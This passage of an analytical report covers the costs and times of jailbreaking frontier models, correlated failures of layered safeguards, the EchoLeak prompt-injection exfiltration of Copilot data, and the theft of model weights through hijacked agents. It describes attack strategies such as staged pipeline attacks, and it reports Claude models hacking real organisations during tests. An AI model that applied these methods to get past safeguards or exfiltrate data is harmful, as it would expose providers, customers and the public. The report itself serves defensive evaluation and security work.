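The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, without counting near-identical jailbreaks as fully separate finds. By that method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. An attacker who skips the cheap first stage would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.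 These ranges exclude biology. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every method, so it is more reliable than any of the prices.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. After 1,000 failures, the true success rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, in which case an attacker would need to try a few hundred combinations on average. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations without success, the figure would have been roughly ten times higher for the same models. The equal figures for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore do not show that the two models are equally robust.

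The prices are also based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and sends fixed prompts through a chat interface. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the model's replies, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore not an adaptive evaluation, and it is least informative about the models that did best.

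The scoring probably missed some jailbreaks. Measured against human judgements of 600 responses, the automated judges counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

#### A minimal standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop every known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or with weapons in the other four domains. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it, because other companies already use defences that would have prevented the failure. Governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI services.

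A developer could pass a fixed standard by training its model against the 67 building blocks, while the model remained vulnerable to new attacks. This is the weakness that Nasr and colleagues describe. FAR.AI has kept some attacks private and plans to update the list, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The tests do suggest that investment matters. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

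Computing power is no longer the main burden of a strong defence, since Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation their classifiers need by a factor of about 40. Staff time and wrongly blocked requests probably matter more. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

### How long experts need

Attacks can also take little time. In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model refused every harmful request that testers made directly. But the testers needed only about 15 minutes to get past its safeguards with the old public jailbreak, and about 45 and 150 minutes with two attacks of their own, according to *Security Stress Test*. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

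The best-known figure for the expert time needed to jailbreak a model is the roughly 40-fold rise that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found between two models. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as an improvement between model generations. The institute is more cautious in its own report, saying that the best-protected models take longer to jailbreak for certain categories of request.

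In his December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute described uneven progress. Jailbreaks took about 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Models' scores on ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, so developers cannot expect smarter models to become robust without specific work on safeguards.

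The figures for 2026 mostly concern hacking, and they do not show another large rise. The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

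The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its hacking ability. OpenAI blocked these attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

These times are hard to compare with the earlier ones because hacking and biology have different safeguards, and the testers have had more practice and better tools. If attackers improved as fast as defenders, experts would take as long as before to break safeguards that had become much stronger.

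The results for GPT-5.5 also show that FAR.AI's lower bound can mislead readers who take it as the price of any attack. In the week of 29 June, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model either. Yet the institute had found one in six hours, which would cost $1,200 at $200 an hour. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, and skill probably explains the rest, because an expert can abandon a poor idea and invent a better one, which a fixed toolkit cannot do. Few people have that skill, so an hourly rate also understates what most criminals would need to spend.

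### What a $330 attack really costs

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330. The attack used 660,000 queries, which raised many flags, and each query revealed only whether the classifier had blocked the input. The cost is far below FAR.AI's $14,200, although the two figures concern different systems and count different things.

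The $330 excludes the work of inventing the attack, which took the institute months. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. If development took six months at $20,000 a month, the first jailbreak would cost about $120,000. But if the method were reused to produce 100 jailbreaks, the average cost would fall to about $1,500. Development costs therefore protect a company well against a lone criminal, but much less against a state or a group that sells jailbreaks to others. The institute withheld some details and all of the code so that other attackers would have to pay for much of the development.

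The institute also worked from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary attacker would have to keep replacing banned accounts during the search. If the classifiers flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. These would cost $3,300 at $1 each, or $660,000 if each required a $200 false identity.

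Accounts cost the attacker far more than queries, as in the earlier calculation about bans. The institute recommends monitoring across many requests, because a classifier that judges each request alone lets the attacker learn from every failed attempt.

Anthropic and OpenAI developed measures against this attack before the institute published it, so $330 is not the price of jailbreaking their current models. But those measures have to block more than the jailbreak the institute found, because the attack is a general search method that an attacker could run again after that jailbreak was fixed.

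### Who finds out about a jailbreak

A company can only fix a jailbreak that it knows about. Established testers can usually reach the right people. For example, the UK institute shared its automated attack with both companies before publication, and FAR.AI sent developers an unredacted version of its leaderboard report. Independent researchers often have no way to reach those people, according to an August 2026 article by Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Gleave.

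OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies use bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and accept the company's grading by unpublished criteria. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without permission. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

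In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Several motives might explain this reluctance. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle such problems because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also suspect that companies fear lawsuits, since a written report of a danger could later help someone prove negligence.

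If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it, anyone can use it without having to find it themselves. Temporary secrecy prevents this, but a permanent ban on disclosure goes further than necessary. If the same jailbreak works on four companies' models and an agreement with one company prevents the researcher from telling the other three, attackers can keep using it on those three companies' models. Attackers also share what they know with each other, and the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking.

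Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to expire after a repair or a fixed period and to let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and pay the finder. They base the clearinghouse on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that center.

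After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic started a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model, with no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may warn other developers, and may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme does not pay them, and it does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has warned that people who find jailbreaks may be tempted to sell them on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

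### How to tell which side is gaining

Gleave has unusually broad experience of attacking language models. He was pessimistic about defence for years, but is now relatively optimistic that developers can contain the worst misuse if they deploy models carefully. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which introduces an interview with him, attributes the change to models that reason before they answer, better monitoring of that reasoning and of the model's internal state, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's strong results on weapons requests. However, his own leaderboard does not show that defenders are ahead, because it leaves out attackers who adapt.

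*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

Testers could measure progress in defence separately from progress in attack by keeping an old system available and attacking it and the new one, each with both old and new tools. The following times are invented.

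| Time to find a universal jailbreak | Last year's safeguards | This year's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attack tools | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| This year's attack tools | 6 minutes | 4 hours |

In this example, the safeguards have become 40 times stronger against last year's tools. But the tools have become ten times better, so real attackers need four times as long as they did a year ago. Defenders are gaining, but much more slowly than tests with the old tools would indicate.

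The testers should have similar skills each year, use the same kinds of harmful request, and work from ordinary accounts that the developer can ban. If a search for a jailbreak fails after 40 hours, for example, they should record it as "more than 40 hours", because leaving out failures would make strong systems look weaker than they are. The attacker's costs should include development time and replacement accounts. The developer's costs should include staff, computing and the legitimate requests that its safeguards block.

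Measuring only the time to the first jailbreak would still not show how well the defender can repair the system, so the same testers should try again after each repair. If the second jailbreak takes six hours, the third 30 and the fourth 150, each repair is removing a large part of what attackers can use. If each one takes about six hours, the repairs are closing individual gaps but leaving others that are just as easy to find. The institute's repeated tests of GPT-5.6 before launch were close to this design, and publishing the time its experts needed in each round would show which pattern they found.

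## Whether layered safeguards fail on the same attacks

Adding a safeguard can make a system much harder to attack or hardly any harder, depending on whether it stops attacks that the existing layers miss. Defence in depth looks best when layers fail independently, because their failure rates then multiply. If one layer misses a share p₁ of attacks and another misses p₂, only p₁ × p₂ should get past both, so two layers that each miss 10% would let through 1%.

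Multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. For any two layers that face the same attacks,

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The table applies the formula to two layers that each miss 10%.

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that pass both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
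| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 (both miss exactly the same attacks) | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second layer stops 36% of the attacks that the first one misses, instead of 90%. The second layer may still be worth adding, but a developer who assumed independence would expect less than a sixth as many successful attacks as actually occur.

### Why layers tend to miss the same attacks

Engineers ran into this problem long before they had to protect language models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-defence program that students at two universities had written separately. Each version gave the right answer in more than 99% of a million test cases. But at least two versions failed in 1,255 of the cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 130 such cases. Several students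 had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry and arithmetic.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) explains why the failures of attack detectors also correlate. Even if two detectors fail independently on any particular attack, their failures correlate overall because some attacks are harder for both. Suppose one attack in five is hard, and each detector misses half of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each then misses 10% of all attacks, and multiplying these rates predicts that 1% will get past both. In fact, a quarter of the hard attacks get past both, which is 5% of all attacks.

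By the same reasoning, layers can stop more attacks than they would if they failed independently. If the second detector had trouble only with a separate fifth of the attacks, no attack would get past both.

### Seven safeguards around two open models

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how often jailbreak defences fail on the same attacks. They tested seven safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with attacks based on 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included filters for unusual text, probes of the model's internal state and a guard classifier that checks both prompts and answers. The automated attacker had information about which defence was in place.

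Whether safeguards "fail together" can mean three different things:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each one?
- Does one and the same prompt get past both safeguards?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled stack?

The formula above applies to identical prompts. Two safeguards might both fail on a request for malware but not on the same prompts, because each catches the prompts that beat the other. Neither kind of overlap predicts how well the safeguards work together, because an attacker facing all of them looks for a prompt that beats them all, and some safeguards change the text that later ones receive.

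#### The same requests

On Vicuna, the requests that got past one safeguard were mostly those that got past another. Excluding the guard classifier, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are not strong evidence of shared blind spots, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack several times with no safeguard present, the successes in one run correlated with those in another at 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that figure by more than 0.03, which is well within the noise.

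The researchers therefore could not attribute the overlap to the safeguards. Much of it arose because the model complies with some requests more readily than others. Adjusting for this difference reduced the average correlation by 71%.

#### The same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards blocked none of them, two others blocked 7 and 30, and the guard classifier blocked 786. The first two had a correlation of 1 only because neither blocked anything.

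A high block rate can mislead too. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely changed how many attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

#### The assembled stack

The guard classifier alone cut the share of requests that succeeded on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. All seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to show that the other six helped.

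Without the guard, the remaining six safeguards each let through between 65% and 75% of requests when attacked separately. Multiplying their rates predicts that 14% of requests would get past all six together. A better prediction is 47%, the share of requests that had beaten every safeguard separately. In fact, 57% got through, not much below the 65% for the best single safeguard.

How well the guard worked depended on the attack. A second automated attack got 19% of requests past it while trying only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the first. The same attack succeeded on 22% of requests when the model had no safeguard, so the guard hardly helped against it. A test with only the first attack would have made the guard look almost sufficient by itself.

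Layering also made the system much less useful. In one set of harmless prompts, 60% were wrongly refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone, but 83% were refused by the full stack. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, and combining them caused refusals that none had caused separately. On a second set of harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the stack refused 398 of 400.

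### How far the results carry to commercial systems

The numbers from this experiment probably do not apply to Claude or ChatGPT. The models were small and old, the attacks used single messages, and most of the safeguards hardly affected the attacker. Companies train their classifiers on far more examples and would not sell a product that refused 83% of harmless requests. The method also works badly on strong safeguards, because a correlation is hard to estimate when almost no attacks get through.

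The warning against multiplying separate failure rates still applies, because it does not depend on the age of the model, and more recent evidence supports it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Four of the safeguards were language models acting as judges, including GPT-5.5 and recent Claude models. Another was a fixed set of 174 rules that search for suspicious patterns. The table shows how many of 560 dangerous actions got past two typical pairs of safeguards.

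| Pair | Missed by each | Predicted for both if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Nearly five times as many actions got past both judges as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict, while the number that got past both the rules and the judge was close to the prediction. Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, where models often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better judges may share more of their remaining mistakes.

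Fixed rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set that covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud services. On another team's examples, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rules' misses overlapped considerably more with the judges' misses. Yang's study also did not test attacks adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can try to avoid them.

The closest evidence on a commercial stack is somewhat more favourable to the defender. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe shared fewer mistakes with their separate classifiers. They trained both on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably comes from how the probe works. However, they measured this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and an attacker who targets both safeguards might find weaknesses that do not appear in those exchanges.

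### Attacks on the whole pipeline

An attacker who knows that a system has several layers can look for an attack that beats the combination. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) showed this for image classifiers in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, where an adaptive attacker defeated three defences that each combined several weaker ones. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's layered defence on a set of severely harmful requests. The defence stopped every ordinary attack, but a staged attack succeeded on 71% of the requests, and a staged attack developed without access to the target system succeeded on 33%.

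The number of attempts such an attack takes depends partly on what the attacker can learn from a refusal. Suppose that each of two independent layers stops all but one attempt in 1,000. An attacker who has to beat both at once, and learns only whether the whole attempt worked, needs about a million attempts on average. An attacker who can work on the layers separately may need only about 2,000.

Providers can make layered safeguards more effective by not revealing which layer blocked a request. This conflicts with being open with customers. For example, Claude Fable 5's users see a notice when a classifier intervenes.

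#### Combining defences at different stages

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) gives a more favourable comparison, covering 19 attacks and 15 defences. Some defences check the prompt, some reword it or add instructions, and others check the answer. The researchers measured how much each combination of defences reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded within a fixed number of attempts. They averaged the results over five representative attacks on two older models.

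| Combination | Average reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompt filters | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Four prompt filters | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Two prompt filters and two answer filters | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Defences at all three stages | 97.4% | −9.2% |

Two filters on the prompt and two on the answer stopped about as many attacks as four on the prompt, but damaged the answers less. The main advantage of filtering at different stages may therefore be that the product stays more useful.

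In these results, too, combined filters reduced attack success less than they would have if they failed independently. In the third row, the two prompt filters alone reduced it to 17.7% of its original level, and the two answer filters alone reduced it to 16.3%. With independent failures, all four together would have reduced it to roughly 3%, but 5.4% remained.

The three-stage combination also reduced successful attacks on two newer small models, by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The combination wrongly refused about 8% of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. Luo and Han selected attacks that had succeeded against undefended models, so the figures apply to attackers who reuse known methods. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, ordinary attacks also failed completely, but an attack aimed at the pipeline then succeeded.

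### Choosing layers that differ

Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others, so the best safeguard to add is often not the one with the lowest failure rate. Suppose a developer who has safeguard A can add either B or C. Two types of attack are equally common, and the safeguards fail independently within each type.

| Share of attacks missed | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
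|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| B | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| C | 2% | 38% | 20% |
| A and B together | 3.2% | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| A and C together | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

C misses twice as many attacks as B, but it is the better addition because it covers A's weakness. C is still better if the attacker always chooses the more promising type of attack, since at most 0.8% of attacks get past A and C, compared with 3.2% for A and B. Average failure rates would not show this, so Littlewood and Strigini advise measuring detectors separately for each type of attack.

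Improving a layer can also be wasted effort if it only catches more of what the other layers already stop. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but a stack of three judges also caught every extra action the new rules caught.

#### Safeguards that do not read text

Classifiers, judges and safety training all depend on interpreting language, so the same misleading prompt may affect several of them. An identity check doesn't have this weakness, because a prompt's wording can't change whether a customer has shown a valid document. A spending limit restricts how much an attacker can try, whatever the prompts contain, and least privilege restricts what an agent can do if a prompt misleads it.

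If each new account could spend only $20, for example, an attacker would need 17 accounts to run the UK AI Security Institute's $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers. At $200 for each false identity, the total cost would rise to more than $3,700, not counting any accounts lost to bans.

These safeguards can still fail along with the others. Companies often relax their classifiers for customers they have vetted, so a criminal who steals such a customer's account gets past the identity check and also faces weaker classifiers. A spending limit would not stop someone who gets the one answer they need from their first prompt.

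### A test for a deployed stack

A provider could measure how much its layers' failures overlap by recording what each layer would have done with every test attack, even after another layer has blocked it. The testers would need a sealed copy of the system in which the model can answer anyway, so that the output filters have something to judge. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of 100,000 attempts. Both would miss about 10 of the same attempts if their failures were independent and about 307 if the failures had a correlation of 0.3, a difference that a test of this size would easily detect.

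Such records cover only the attacks that the testers tried. The provider should also have teams of similar skill attack the full system and versions with one layer removed, all with the same budget. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours against the full system and 38 without a particular classifier, that classifier adds little. If removing it cuts the time to 5 hours, it stops many attacks that the other layers miss.

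The teams should use several kinds of attack, because the guard classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment looked excellent against only one of the two attacks tested. They should also face the usual identity checks, spending limits and bans, and repeat the attacks to measure how much results vary by chance. Finally, the provider should send harmless requests through each version, since a layer that adds 35 hours to an attack may not be worth keeping if it also blocks a large share of customers' work.

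## Why the risk of exfiltration changes the calculation

Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data from its owner's control. The first successful attack often does all the harm, because the owner cannot take back a copy. In those cases, a safeguard that makes successful attacks a hundred times rarer may be almost no help, even though it would be a large improvement against attacks that each do a little harm.

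### When only the first success matters

The table applies the formula for repeated attempts to a million independent attacks on one system.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

If harm grows with each success, the expected loss is

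harm per success × expected number of successes

If the first success completes the harm, it is

total harm × chance of at least one success

If attackers make a million attempts at a fraud that costs the victim $1,000 each time it succeeds, cutting the success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the expected loss from $10 million to $100,000. If they instead make a million attempts to steal a secret file worth $1 billion, they need to succeed only once, so the same improvement leaves the expected loss at practically $1 billion. Reducing that loss to $10 million would require a success rate of about 1 in 100 million.

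Testing alone could hardly establish such a rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would take about 300 million consecutive failed attempts, but Anthropic's largest test of its classifier designs had 695,000 attempts.

Many losses fall between these extremes, and a provider and its customers can judge the same theft differently. If attackers steal from 50 customers instead of 5,000, the provider has prevented most of the harm, but a customer among those 50 may still have lost their only valuable secret.

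### Private data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails, chats and documents. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs reported a flaw in it, named EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract this material with a prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker needed only to send one email, with no account at the target company and no click from the victim.

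The flaw could expose chat histories, documents and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. There was no evidence that criminals had used it.

Copilot already had several protections, including a classifier for prompt injections, and the attack got past them one after another. Willison (2025) traces this leak and similar ones in a dozen other products to the same combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. An email assistant can hardly avoid the first two, so the developer's best option is often to restrict what data the assistant can send out. CaMeL's rules about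 who may receive which data are one way to do this.

The repair came about four months after the report, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. The repair would not have helped a company whose files had already been stolen. The company could change any stolen passwords, but a rival that had read its takeover plans would still know them.

#### The intrusion at Anthropic

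Cathedral, a security start-up, announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, without having to attack Claude.

According to Cathedral's draft report, the material the agents reached included pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff shut off the access the same day.

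The two companies dispute how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the implications for national security and did not disclose all its testing. Cathedral says it took as little data as possible. Cathedral is a security start-up that benefits from an alarming story, while Anthropic benefits from a reassuring one, so neither account is enough to show who is right.

The intrusion is also only weak evidence that Anthropic's weights are safe, because testers who limit what they touch may stop long before a thief would. But it illustrates the benefit of keeping systems separate, since being able to read salary records did not give the attacker access to the weights.

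### When the stolen file is the model

Jailbreaking a public chat service does not give the user the model's weights. The model uses the weights to produce text, but it cannot open the file that contains them. A thief needs access to the developer's computers, which an AI assistant used inside the company could provide.

Engineers at AI developers use agents to write code, search documents and run experiments. These agents may read a web page or outside software that contains a prompt injection. If an agent can also read the model's weights and send data out, all three of Willison's conditions are present, with the weights as the private data.

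Whether a hijacked agent can steal the weights depends heavily on its permissions. If a company's agents read a million outside documents a year, and one document in 10,000 hijacks the agent that reads it, there will be about 100 hijackings a year. If one agent in 100 has access to the weights, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the hijacked agents can access them. If only one agent in 10,000 has access, the chance falls to 1%.

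The second company has reached the rate of one in 100 million per document, although its agents are as easy to fool as the first company's:

1/10,000 (hijacked) × 1/10,000 (has access) = 1/100,000,000

Least privilege can therefore achieve what safety training and classifiers probably cannot. But the multiplication assumes that attackers hijack agents at random. An attacker who knows which engineers work with the weights will target their agents, which makes the risk much higher than 1%.

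#### Why the service's safeguards stop mattering

Once thieves have a working copy of the weights, the developer's classifiers, monitoring and bans no longer apply to them, just as they don't apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the result as "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report on preventing such thefts.

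Safety training is the only safeguard that remains when someone steals a model's weights, and the thief can remove it with further training. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak then no longer protects the developer, and the thief gets the model's full ability, without the loss of performance that jailbreaks can cause (the "jailbreak tax").

A developer that chooses to publish a model's weights can filter the training data and test the model beforehand. If the weights are stolen instead, the developer may not know. According to SecurityWeek, a capable attacker can copy weights without altering the original file.

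If the developer does find out, it can only ask people to delete their copies. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. Copies kept circulating despite Meta's efforts to remove them. LLaMA could do little harm by today's standards, but a more dangerous model would have been just as hard to recall.

### RAND's security levels

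How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. In RAND's report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identify 38 distinct attack methods, sort attackers by their resources, and define five security levels, each of which should usually stop one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker the defences should usually stop | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
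| SL2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency, in one of its top-priority operations | $1 billion |

The levels define "secure" by the kind of attacker a company can withstand. A company at SL3 might hold off a ransomware gang for years and still lose its model weights the first time a foreign intelligence service makes a serious effort to steal them.

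Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and allowing fewer people to read them. They also recommend programmes to detect disloyal employees, outside testers who imitate realistic attackers, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. These measures mostly reduce the routes to the weights. They do not depend on a language model's judgement, so a cleverly worded prompt cannot bypass them.

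The know-how behind a model is a valuable secret, like its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to this know-how, with 44 ways to attack it and five further levels. Know-how is harder to guard than a file because it is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Cathedral's agents never reached Anthropic's weights, but meeting transcripts and messages about advanced models tend to contain such know-how. An attacker who obtained enough of it might be able to train a similar model, though only with a great deal of computing power.

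### Slowing the theft down

The weights of a large model are a very big file, and the defender can take advantage of this. The time needed to copy them out is

size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes, so an attacker could finish before anyone had read the alert. If the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the systems that hold the weights, the same copy takes 100 days.

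The thief has to escape notice on every one of those 100 days, so repetition favours the defender. The table is based on the assumption that monitoring has a fixed, independent chance of catching the transfer each day.

| Amount to copy | Days needed | Chance of finishing, 2% daily detection | Chance of finishing, 5% daily detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 100 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 500 gigabytes | 50 | 36% | 8% |
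| 250 gigabytes | 25 | 60% | 28% |

A thief might need only the smaller amounts because a model usually still works, though slightly less well, when its weights are stored less precisely. Stopping the transfer partway also helps a great deal, because half of a model's weights will not run as they are, unlike half of a company's emails, which a thief could still read.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits of this kind as part of a stricter security standard called ASL-3. The company restricts how fast data can leave the computing environments that contain its model weights, so that a large transfer stands out and staff can block it. It expected to tighten the limits until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to take a model unnoticed. It gave no figures, and it did not design the standard to stop a state that specifically targets the company.

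#### Gaps in a limit

A limit on outgoing data works only if it covers every way the data can leave. If 20 machines may each send 10 gigabytes a day, together they can send a terabyte in five days. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop an employee from carrying data out on a portable drive, so the company needs physical controls too.

It is harder to limit outgoing data when it includes the product's own answers. A popular service may well send its customers more than 10 gigabytes of text in a day, which is 2.5 billion tokens at about four bytes per token, so the company cannot apply one small limit to everything. It could send answers through a separate gateway that passes only text and counts how much each customer receives, and keep the strict limit for all other traffic. An attacker who controlled the servers might still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, but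 would need many customer accounts and a long time.

### Isolation

The strictest protection is an air gap, meaning the computer has no network connection. A developer could keep backup copies and unreleased models this way, but not a model that answers the public, because that model has to receive questions and send answers over a network.

Isolating such a model means removing every connection the service does not need. The servers that hold the weights would accept prompts and return text, but block connections from office laptops, personnel software and internal assistants. Engineers would need a second person's approval to copy the weights.

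People can easily overestimate how isolated a system is. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during its own tests. Cybersecurity experts interviewed for CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* said that environments described as highly isolated may still contain paths that an advanced model can find if it persists. One of them, Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, called for true air gaps in such tests. Operators of production systems that have to stay connected should have skilled testers look for forgotten paths, and repeat the search after each change to the network.

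### What attackers could do by late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tested how well leading models can break through the defences of Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. According to the institute, the network had stronger defences than the one Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat in April, and had no planted way in.

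Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break through the network without human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
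| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can receive that rating if it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

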